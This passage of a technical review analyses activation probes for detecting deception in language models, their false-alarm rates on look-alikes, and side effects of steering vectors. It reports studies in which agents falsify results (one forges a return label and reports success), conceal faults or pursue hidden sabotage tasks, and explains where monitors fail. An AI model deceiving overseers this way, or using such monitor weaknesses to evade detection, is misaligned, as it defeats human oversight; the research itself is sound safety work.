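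The problem appears only on data where the two labels differ. For example, the first number in an activation might be 1 for false answers and −1 for true ones, and the second might be 1 for misleading answers and −1 for straightforward ones. If the two numbers are always equal on the training data, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same scores there and have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1. On a test set of factory-test answers, which are true but misleading, and obvious jokes, which are false but mislead nobody, the scores are exactly opposite and the Mahalanobis cosine is −1. The ordinary cosine is 0 in both cases. Similarity between detectors therefore depends on the data used to compare them, and a high value on the training data doesn't show whether they will agree on cases that the training data leave out.

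*The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be the model's ally or its rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and their meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe can't succeed by detecting a particular letter.

On ally trials, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either one, and no fitting method can determine which. On rival trials they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

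A 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, rewarded for playing the game well, gave a false answer on every rival trial. At its last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, because they ranked the trials almost perfectly by the expected answer instead. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit could still be read from them. An auditor with only the first result could have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

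The inversion did not occur in two other models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit. Their probes, trained on ally trials, had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.97 on rival trials. Testing a probe on more trials of the kind it was trained on doesn't show whether it will invert on another kind. Under one version of the prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On rival trials, the probe trained under that prompt scored 0.080, while the one carried over from another prompt scored 0.986.

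Training on both kinds of trial fixed the problem, but it requires labeled examples of deception. The probes trained this way also had about twice as many examples. The main experiments state the bit in the prompt, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input rather than a conclusion the model reached. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of trial could still recover it in one Gemma model, but only in the later layers.

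### Aliasing in existing lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the same weakness in eight published probes. They built three tests in which true answers are, respectively, less probable than false ones, contrary to the beliefs of a character the model is playing, or in breach of an instruction. In the third test, the prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

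Every earlier probe failed at least one test. On the third test, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all but one probe mostly ranked the answers backwards, with AUROCs of 0.03 to 0.39. The remaining probe scored 0.96 on that test but 0.00 on the test of the character's beliefs. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually also follow instructions, so these probes had largely learned to detect compliance.

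The researchers then trained a new probe on simple facts and on examples in which the prompt requires a wrong answer. They paired each of these prompts with both the right and the wrong answer and labeled the answers by truth. The probe scored 1.000 on all three tests. This is weak evidence on its own, because the added examples were designed to separate truth from compliance and probability.

A better test used 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, whose beliefs contradict the facts. The researchers placed true and false answers after the same description of the character, so the probe could not infer the label from the prompt. The new probe's AUROC was 0.976, versus 0.901 for the best earlier probe. Some aliases probably remain. In a Gemma 4 model, one of the earlier probes passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the characters.

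A large and varied training set can separate the target behavior from many features that tend to occur with it. *Telling FIBS* trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive. A probe therefore can't succeed by treating every reply that follows a lie as another lie.

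The researchers then tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. The denial was true for one and a lie for the other, but the transcripts were otherwise alike, so a reader could not have told them apart. The strongest probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. It was a small neural network that combined many layers and tokens, so the formulas for linear probes don't apply to it. The result is good evidence that a detector can transfer to a new kind of lie. It doesn't show whether the probe would catch the factory-test answer, because the training labels mark only falsehood.

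### Choosing which directions to keep

Another approach keeps the original training examples but restricts the directions that a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on two datasets about concealed insider trading and one about deliberate underperformance. Probes that could use all directions had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.87 on the insider trading datasets and 0.61 on the underperformance dataset.

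Researchers used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They repeatedly added whichever direction most improved AUROC on labeled examples from the target dataset, and stopped when none helped. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. With 8 to 15 directions, AUROC on separate target examples rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 for underperformance, close to the values for probes trained on the target datasets. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect the target behaviors, and the original probes had failed because they relied on the wrong directions.

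Simpler rules did not find these directions reliably. Choosing the directions with the most variance worked only on the easier insider-trading dataset. This fits with the Mahalanobis cosine, where variance determines how much a direction can affect the scores, not whether it means the same thing in both datasets. Choosing those with the largest weights in the original probe gave no real improvement. Even using the largest weights in a probe trained on the target performed below chance for underperformance. A direction may separate the classes in both datasets but point the opposite way in one of them, and weights learned from role-play would then make detection worse.

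Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target examples. For each of the 100 directions, they gave a language model the role-play examples that scored highest and lowest, then asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions achieved 78% of the possible improvement on the harder insider-trading dataset, reaching an AUROC of 0.88. On underperformance it achieved only 25%, reaching 0.66.

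The study covers one model and one source of training data, and the gain was smaller on the target least like the training examples. For the vacuum seller, the method could help remove directions that reflect product names or sales talk. But if every training example combines falsehood with misleading intent, the method can't show which of the two the remaining directions track.

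## False alarms on harmless look-alikes

Most of an assistant's answers are honest, so a monitor that classifies nearly all of them correctly can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones. If 1 in 1,000 of the vacuum seller's answers is deceptive and the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1%, then 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones, and the monitor flags 999 of the honest ones. The table gives the rest of the calculation, using the hit rate implied by each d'.

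| d' | Deceptive answers flagged | Honest answers flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 37 | 999 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 75 | 999 | 7.0% |
| No limit (every lie caught) | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |

The general formula is

share of real alarms = πH / [πH + (1 − π)FA]

where π is the base rate (the share of all answers that are deceptive), H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate hardly helps in this example, because even a monitor that caught every lie would be wrong about 91% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be real at a d' of 3, the criterion would have to be so high that the monitor flagged only 0.035% of honest answers. It would then catch about 35% of the deceptive ones.

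Test sets often hide this problem because they contain many more positive cases than real use. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 agent runs had failed, and 97% to 99% of a detector's flags were right. The detector caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. At those rates, 25% of its flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be right if 1% failed.

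*PreAct-Bench* (2026) corrects for this by assuming a base rate of 8%. That figure is for malicious user requests, and it stands in for the rate of model misbehavior, which is unknown. The paper calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that barely met both conditions would have a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

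### False alarms per answer and per conversation

A customer may ask the vacuum seller ten questions, and each answer gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If the rate per answer is p and the chances are independent, the rate over n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a 5% false-alarm rate becomes a 23% chance of at least one false alarm over five opportunities, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. The increase is smaller if false alarms tend to fall in the same conversations. Because false alarms accumulate and a single one can interrupt harmless work, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its criteria by the share of whole sessions flagged.

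Gao tested monitors that use an agent's activations to predict, before it acts, whether it will carry out instructions planted in the tool results it reads. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, but with its criterion set to raise false alarms in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set to a limit of 10%, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and treats the result as preliminary.

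The criterion itself is hard to set at low rates. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below some limit, a developer needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − limit)

independent harmless cases. That means 59 cases for a limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 8,600 for the 0.035% in the earlier calculation. The cases also have to resemble the ones that the monitor will meet in use.

### A high AUROC with few detections

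Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and shopping, and put them under pressure with broken tools, usage limits or orders from a supposed authority. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label that it couldn't open. It wrote its own "return label" file, sent that instead and reported success. A language model compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done and sorted the deceptive ones into three types:

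- **Falsification:** an explicit claim that the record contradicts, like the denial of the battery fault.
- **Concealment:** leaving out a known and important fact from a report that implies completeness, like silence about the battery.
- **Equivocation:** evasive, downplaying or redirecting wording about a known problem, which is where the factory-test answer would fall.

The researchers then ran the transcripts through a separate open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe for each type on its activations. The activations therefore come from a model reading about the deception rather than from the agent that committed it. The table gives false-alarm rates per harmless turn and hit rates per run.

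| Target | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three types combined | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

Under the equal-spread assumptions, an AUROC of 0.979 would give a hit rate of about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate and 89% at 5%. The falsification probe did much worse than predicted at 1% and better at 5%. A small group of harmless turns with very high scores would produce that pattern, because the criterion has to be set above almost all of them to reach a 1% false-alarm rate. The estimates are rough, since 18.9% is only seven runs.

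Zhang and colleagues give no separate probe results for concealment or equivocation. The combined test provides almost no information about them, because it has only two more deceptive runs than the falsification test. Those two runs can't explain the lower hit rate, since missing both would still leave 95% at the 5% setting. The combined detector raises an alarm when any of its three probes does, so each probe probably needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same. Some falsifications would then go undetected. Adding a probe for misleading answers could therefore make the detector worse at catching plain lies.

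The judge also very rarely identified equivocation. Across nine models, it assigned a type to 414 deceptive runs, of which 343 were falsification, 69 concealment and two equivocation. Either the agents seldom equivocated or the judge often missed it.

### Why look-alikes set off the alarm

A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary text can greatly underestimate the rate on harmless look-alikes, which may score as high as the target behavior. Suppose a developer sets the criterion so that 1% of ordinary honest answers exceed it, which puts it 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If lies and harmless answers such as jokes or lines for a play both average 3 standard deviations above ordinary answers, 75% of each will set off the alarm.

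If these look-alikes make up 10% of honest answers, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 8.4%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the share of alarms that are real falls from 7% to 0.9%. The same monitor would still look accurate on the ordinary answers.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured false alarms on harmless look-alikes for two deception probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had released for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The instruction probe was trained on factual statements placed after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and the role-play probe on scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. The researchers reused many of the same false sentences from a deception dataset in innocent settings. For example, a student's made-up excuse to a teacher is a lie, but it is harmless when an actor rehearses it.

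| Harmless case | What the model does | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Calls the Mona Lisa an unknown painting, with obvious irony | 87% to 100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | Invents a silly fact about the Eiffel Tower as part of a game | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | Repeats a student's false excuse as a line in a scene | 87% to 100% |
| Counterfactual | Answers within an imagined situation | 87% to 100% |
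| Medieval peasant | States beliefs that fit the character | 4% (instruction probe), 96% (role-play probe) |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | Answers as an alien, or rewrites or translates someone else's lie | Below 36% |

The probes don't simply detect falsehood. Recital and translation both start from lies the model told in role-play, but translation caused far fewer false alarms. The alien cases are less informative because some of the answers may be true. In the published example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to role-play framing, false statements or deception as a topic, and they caution that other probes may behave differently. They averaged scores over whole responses, but the instruction probe was trained on unfinished sentences, and this mismatch may have added to its false alarms.

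A developer has to decide which cases are harmless before counting false alarms. Gupta and colleagues count a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs as honest because the character isn't trying to deceive anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count a medieval physician's mistaken beliefs as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition because users would see the same false content whatever caused it. A probe that satisfies one definition will fail the other team's test. The first definition seems more useful for an assistant that writes fiction, while the second suits an assistant that might slip into the role of a conspiracy theorist when someone asks for medical advice.

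### When the honest answer looks deceptive

A truthful answer can also be a look-alike if the model gives it under pressure to lie. The sales instructions in *Can LLMs Lie?* created this pressure, and the vacuum seller faces it whenever it admits the battery fault. In a real example from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the prompt told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. A general deception probe flagged the answer, but a probe built to detect overt lies correctly scored it as honest.

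Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe classifies a truthful answer as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. This is one example, but it agrees with von Klinski and colleagues' finding that many probes had learned to detect compliance with instructions.

In another test, von Klinski and colleagues first compared truthful answers from an ordinary assistant with false answers from the model playing a character. The instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.862, and a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" had 0.901. A probe can do well in this comparison by detecting role-play. They then placed both kinds of answer after the same description of the character, which turned the truthful answers into look-alikes. The AUROCs fell to 0.438 and 0.328. Under the equal-spread assumptions, d' fell from 1.5 to −0.2 for the first probe and from 1.8 to −0.6 for the second.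 On average, both probes now rated the truthful answers as more suspicious than the false ones.

### Matching the probe to the kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues also asked whether a developer could avoid such failures by choosing a probe for the expected kind of deception. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with the same method as the instruction probe. Each training pair used the same factual statement as the response to an honest instruction and to a dishonest one. They left out the last five tokens of each response so that the probe would learn the effect of the instruction rather than whether the completed statement was true.

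Across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens, the instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and no other factor accounted for more than 3%. In a repeat of the experiment on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the instruction accounted for 71.0%. Changing the wording that separates honest from dishonest examples therefore affects AUROC much more than changing the facts.

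The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, two of which are close to the subtle answers in the vacuum example. "Partial truth" tells the model to share some of the truth and omit important details. "Trick" tells it to mislead without lying by answering about something different but related. The factory-test answer almost fits this description.

Of the ten datasets tested, the probes differed most on one in which models face pressure to lie about facts they know. The general probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The probe for dishonesty under pressure reached 0.697, a large improvement but not enough for a useful alarm. If the scores for lies and honest answers have equal spreads, this AUROC means a d' of 0.73, and the probe would catch about 5% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

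How much a developer would gain in practice depends on how they choose the probe:

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC over ten datasets | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| General probe | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for all datasets, chosen on separate validation examples | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best of the 16 types for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 | +0.108 |

The larger gain is partly due to luck, because the best of 16 imperfect probes will usually perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data. The smaller gain is closer to what a developer could expect, although even those validation examples came from three of the ten datasets.

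Natarajan and colleagues argue that a developer who knows the type of deception in advance could achieve the larger gain. Their first evidence comes from artificial examples of each type. The matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the general probe for 12. But the researchers had told the model which type of deception to use in these examples, and real deception isn't labeled by type.

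In their second test, they split each dataset in half and chose the probe that did best on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. For the dataset with pressure to lie, they chose the same probe in nine of ten splits. This test requires labeled examples of the deception that the developer wants to catch. A developer with such examples can train a probe on them directly, and probes trained this way had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

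The types also overlap. When the researchers grouped the probes by the correlation between their scores, five clusters appeared:

- Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie, with a correlation of 0.85 within the cluster.
- Bluff, concealment, impersonation, overt lie, partial truth and dishonesty under pressure, with a correlation of 0.53.
- Backstabbing, hoax and pretense, with a correlation of 0.59.
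- Counterfeit evidence, on its own.
- Control probes for harmless behaviors such as joking and role-play.

The probe for partial truth clusters with the one for overt lies, while the probe for misleading without lying clusters with those for evasion and white lies. This is weak evidence that silence about the battery is closer to denial than the factory-test answer is. The clusters compare how instructions affect a model that is stating simple facts, and the training examples did not require the model to mislead anyone.

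### The best evidence for detectors

The probes in *Telling FIBS* perform much better than any of these. They distinguished true denials of a hidden goal from false ones, and detected sabotage by agents on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret side task that the user had not requested. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read the agents' actions as text.

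The advantage was larger at a low false-alarm rate. On the largest Qwen model tested, one probe and a text monitor were each set to flag 1% of harmless steps. The probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after sabotage began. This is strong evidence that activations can support a useful monitor. Performance was still improving as the researchers added training data.

The hidden-goal test is the most demanding look-alike test among these studies, because the text gave no clue to which denials were lies. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. This result weakens the idea that false alarms on look-alikes are unavoidable. However, if only 1 in 1,000 denials were a lie, about 3% of the flagged denials would be lies.

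The sabotage results are less informative about look-alikes because the harmless cases were steps from agents doing ordinary work, not fiction, sarcasm or translation. The researchers set the criteria for the 1% comparison on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new data. The 1% rate is also per step. SHADE-Arena runs with the three largest models averaged roughly 34 steps, so if the steps were independent, about 29% of harmless runs would have at least one false alarm.

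The probes also needed a suitable question. After each step, the researchers added a question to the transcript and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On BashArena's long runs, a general question about actions the user hadn't requested led to false alarms, so they asked specifically about a hidden side task. A developer who doesn't know what kind of misconduct to ask about may get worse results. The researchers say that false positives may be a challenge in real deployments.

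For the vacuum seller, the main limitation is still that the training labels exclude statements that are misleading but true, so even a probe that learned those labels perfectly would not flag the factory-test answer.

### Would d' have predicted these failures?

None of these studies reports d' between a target and its look-alikes, but some measured AUROC on suitable pairs, which can be converted to d' under the equal-spread assumptions. Von Klinski and colleagues measured it between true and false answers placed after the same character description. *Telling FIBS* reports an AUROC of 0.995 between the two kinds of denial, which corresponds to a d' of 3.6. Gupta and colleagues measured only false-alarm rates.

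The general probe failed because it used the wrong direction. Honest and deceptive answers were still separable in the dataset where it scored 0.374, despite the pressure to lie. Across the ten datasets, probes trained on each dataset's own data were almost always nearly perfect. The d' of the best possible probe would therefore not have predicted the failures.

The d' along the monitor's own direction is more useful. If a developer had measured it between lies and truthful answers given in a role, the negative values would have exposed the problem before deployment. It has limited value as a prediction, though, because measuring it requires labeled look-alikes, which the developer could use to measure false alarms directly.

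Even this d' doesn't determine the false-alarm rate. Suppose fictional settings raise every score by 3 standard deviations, so harmless fiction averages 3 and lies told within a story average 6. The d' between them is still 3, but a criterion of 2.33 flags 75% of the harmless fiction. A higher criterion for fiction would bring false alarms back to 1% and still catch 75% of those lies. If harmless fiction and lies both averaged 3, no criterion could separate them. The rates of 87% to 100% that Gupta and colleagues found could come from either situation, and each would need a different remedy.

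A developer testing a monitor for the vacuum seller should therefore collect a set of each kind of look-alike, record the share that the monitor flags at its normal criterion, and calculate d' between that set and the misleading answers. One set could contain honest denials about vacuums with no faults. Another could contain admissions of a fault by a seller told to close the sale. A third could use the factory-test sentence to answer a customer who asked how the company tests its batteries, where it misleads nobody. If the monitor flags none of 299 independent examples in a set, the developer can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate for that kind of answer is below 1%.

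## When steering one behavior changes a similar one

Suppose a developer steers the vacuum seller away from misleading answers and finds that it has also become blunt with customers. This spillover would suggest entanglement, a link between two behaviors such that steering one also changes the other. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites more serious real cases. A "happiness" vector made a model comply with harmful requests, and an attempt to raise a model's awareness of gender bias worsened its age bias.

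### Three causes of entanglement

Two behaviors can overlap in meaning. Tactful and misleading answers both leave things unsaid, so a push toward saying everything would reduce both.

Two behaviors can also occur together in the data. If most of the misleading answers in the developer's examples are friendly and most of the honest ones are curt, the difference in averages will include friendliness, even if the model represents friendliness and misleading behavior separately. The model may also have learned to associate the two from text in which salespeople are both friendly and misleading.

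Finally, the model may store unrelated features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, though the features then interfere slightly with each other.

These causes should have different effects. An overlap in meaning should appear in most capable models, and removing it should weaken the target behavior. An overlap that comes from an accident of the examples should disappear when the developer matches them better. Superposition should link unrelated behaviors, and the links should differ between models. The size of the overlap also helps identify its cause. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with a magnitude of about 0.016, so a cosine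 of 0.6 probably reflects meaning or data.

### What removing the shared part costs

Let a be the direction for misleading answers and b the direction for tact, each with a length of 1, and suppose their cosine similarity is 0.6. We can write them as a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). A push of 1 along a then moves the activation 0.6 along b:

movement along b = length of push × cosine similarity

Steering away from misleading answers by 1 therefore lowers tact by 0.6. The developer can prevent this by subtracting the part of a that lies along b:

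a − 0.6b = (0.64, −0.48)

This vector is perpendicular to b, but it moves the activation only 0.64 along a. Restoring the full movement requires scaling the vector to length 1.25. In general, if a and b have cosine similarity c, the cleaned vector keeps 1 − c² of the movement along a, and restoring the full movement requires scaling it to length 1/√(1 − c²).

The values below are calculated, not measured. The last column uses Wolf and colleagues' assumption that damage to unrelated answers grows with the square of the shift.

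| Cosine similarity | Movement toward target after removal | Push needed to restore it | Damage compared with original push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.05 | 1.1 times |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.29 | 5.3 times |
| 0.99 | 2% | 7.09 | 50 times |

Removing the part that two steering vectors share weakens a vector only slightly when the behaviors are loosely related, but severely when they are close. The effect on behavior also depends on why the vectors overlap. If misleading answers and tact overlap because both leave things unsaid, removal takes out part of what makes an answer misleading, and steering more strongly with the cleaned vector won't restore it. If the shared part is friendliness that came from the examples, removing it does no harm.

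The calculation assumes that position along b determines how tactful the answer is. Earlier sections showed that the direction that separates two behaviors can differ from the direction that controls them, so experiments are needed to test whether cosine similarity predicts spillover.

### Spillover between semantic scales

The most direct test is in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* by Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026). They used 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, on which 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words. For each scale, they built a direction by averaging the difference between opposites across ten pairs.

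They then asked Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters which end of a scale they associated with a word, such as whether "piano" was more soft or hard. As the model processed the question, they added the direction of a different scale, such as beautiful–ugly, to its activations. They did this only at the word being rated, so steering could not directly force the next token. Every added vector was a third as long as the activation it changed, so no scale had an advantage from a longer vector. They measured spillover as the change in the probability of the answer "soft".

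Spillover was larger when two scales' directions were closer, and the sign of the cosine between them predicted which way the spillover went. Kozlowski and Boutyline call this relation strongly predictive, and it held in both Llama models and in two Qwen models.

Two directions also tended to align when people's ratings on the corresponding scales rose and fell together. Three components accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the directions had been perpendicular, three components would have accounted for about 9%. These results favor meaning or co-occurrence over superposition as the cause of the entanglement, but they don't show which of the two is responsible, because people may associate beauty with softness for either reason.

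The main component in both the human and the model data was a contrast between good and bad, so much of the spillover could come from making a word seem generally better or worse. To find out whether finer similarities also matter, researchers would have to remove that component and test whether cosine similarity still predicts the remaining spillover.

Kozlowski and Boutyline also left out four scales that were too close to others. For example, they did not keep both trustworthy–untrustworthy and true–untrue. The experiment therefore shows that angles predict spillover across a wide range of scales, but it is weaker evidence about near neighbors like omission and the factory-test answer.

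Steering had about a tenth of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter model, on the target scale as well as on the others. A developer who looked only at the small spillover might conclude that the larger model keeps its concepts separate, when steering had only affected it less overall. Probabilities near 0 or 1 can also hide spillover. In the smaller Qwen model, many pairs of scales seemed to have no effect on each other until the researchers measured the change in log-odds. If a vacuum seller's log-odds of denying the fault rose by 1, the share of answers containing a denial would rise from 1% to only 2.7%, or from 50% to 73%, depending on where it started.

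### Side effects of steering refusal, hallucination and bias

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one safety-relevant behavior affects others. They applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to suppress refusal of harmful requests, reduce hallucination or reduce social bias. They also tested each steered model on all the behaviors they were not trying to change.

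The table gives the typical size of the side effects in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared change in score. It leaves out political views because there is no agreement on which direction is better.

| Behavior measured | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
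| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Truthfulness and faithful rewording | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The social behaviors were sycophancy, favoring certain products, claiming human traits and encouraging users to become attached. Suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse. Similarity of meaning could explain this, since complying with a harmful request and agreeing with a mistaken user both involve going along with someone. Reasoning, which has little to do with any of the targets, hardly changed. When each side effect was weighted by its squared size, 84% of the total was harmful.

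Other results are difficult to explain by meaning:

- Reducing one kind of hallucination, in which the model contradicts the text it has been given, moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.
- Suppressing refusal made Llama much more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral judgment, but had negligible effects on both in Qwen-2.5-7B.
- Steering Llama toward better moral judgment increased its social bias with two of the methods.
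- Reducing stereotyped answers in Qwen could make it agree more with openly toxic statements, although both count as bias.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as a possible cause, and the differences between models fit that idea. But the side effects also varied by method within a single model. When the researchers steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, a vector from principal component analysis made it more faithful to the text it had been given, while contrastive activation addition made it less so. The model and target behavior were the same, so the difference must come from the vectors and how the researchers applied them. Spillover therefore depends partly on the intervention, and a single number for the similarity of two behaviors can't fully predict it.

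Steering changed refusal far more than it changed bias, so the columns don't compare the targets fairly. On two of the three models, the best methods closed more than half of the gap to complete compliance with harmful requests, while bias steering closed less than a fifth of its gap. The figures for social behaviors are also rough, because they come from about 110 prompts per behavior and were scored by GPT-4o, whose scores agree only moderately well with human ratings on this kind of question.

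One way to reduce side effects is to steer only when the prompt resembles the cases that need it. The researchers added a gate that decides this by comparing the prompt's activation with a reference direction. For refusal, the gate kept the full effect of steering with much less spillover. But like a monitor, it has trouble telling similar prompts apart, and it worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked too much like the ordinary instructions used to calibrate it.

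### Harmful answers and the language of the reply

Removing harmful behavior can change the language a model replies in. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that predicted harmful answers and features that predicted the language of the prompt. They took the top five of each, matched each harm feature with the most similar language feature, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities.

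In one experiment they switched off the five harm features in a Llama model while it answered dangerous requests in four languages.

| Language | Overlap between harm and language features | Fall in harmful answers (points) | Shift away from the language | Fully fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.182 | 7.1 | 0.039 | 93% |
| Arabic | 0.325 | 7.2 | 0.105 | 88% |
| Chinese | 0.414 | 6.8 | 0.225 | 80% |
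| Vietnamese | 0.470 | 6.9 | 0.195 | 80% |

The intended effect was almost the same in every language, so differences in how well the intervention worked can't explain the differences in side effects. Side effects were generally larger where the overlap was greater, although Chinese and Vietnamese were in the reverse order. Four languages are too few to establish how strong the relation is.

Comparisons between models show the same pattern less clearly. Switching off harm features in Hindi shifted the language substantially in Llama and Qwen, where the overlap was above 0.5, but not in Gemma, where it was 0.04. The intervention also reduced harmful answers by only 31% in Gemma, compared with 70% in Llama and 61% in Qwen, so its weaker effect may partly explain why Gemma's language didn't shift substantially.

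The largest effect occurred with Vietnamese prompts. The researchers removed the features for harmless answers and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where the two languages' harm features were very similar and both overlapped with language features, the share of text in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points. In Llama, where the two sets had almost no overlap, it fell by less than half a percentage point.

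Upadhyaya and Sikdar then repeated the Qwen experiment with features chosen to be nearly perpendicular to the language features. The language shift almost disappeared, but the safety gain was smaller.

| Features used | Overlap with language features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Relative fall | Loss of Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.45 to 0.47 | 19.6% | 15.6% | 20.4% | 61 points |
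| Chosen to avoid overlap | 0.03 to 0.04 | 19.6% | 17.2% | 12.4% | About 1 point |

We would expect this from the calculation with two vectors, but the evidence that the replacement features worked less well is weak. The two final rates differ by 1.6 points, while the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.7 points with 1,500 answers for each rate, the size of the researchers' test set. The replacement features were also not the best predictors of harm, so they might have worked less well regardless of their angle to the language features.

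The scoring is another problem, because the language models that judged harmfulness were instructed to count incoherent answers as safe. With the top features, only 64% of Qwen's answers were fully fluent, so some of the measured gain in safety may have come from incoherent answers. The benefit of avoiding the overlap is therefore much clearer than the drawback.

### When overlap does not predict what changes

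Mathematics allows a stricter test of similarity because definitions fix how its concepts are related. For example, every abelian group is a group, so "group" is a parent of "abelian group". In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, Gangloff (2026) built a vector for each of 136 concepts by averaging the activations at the end of texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. Gangloff then added the vector of a concept's parent while two reasoning models continued texts about that concept.

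To measure the effect, Gangloff ran the finished text through the unsteered model and projected its activations onto all 136 vectors. The parent, which Gangloff had steered toward, moved more than its relatives did on average, and much more than unrelated concepts. But it typically ranked only between 17th and 48th, so at least 16 other concepts usually moved more. This is partly a limitation of the measure, because the parent ranked only 44th to 86th when Gangloff inserted real sentences about it instead of steering.

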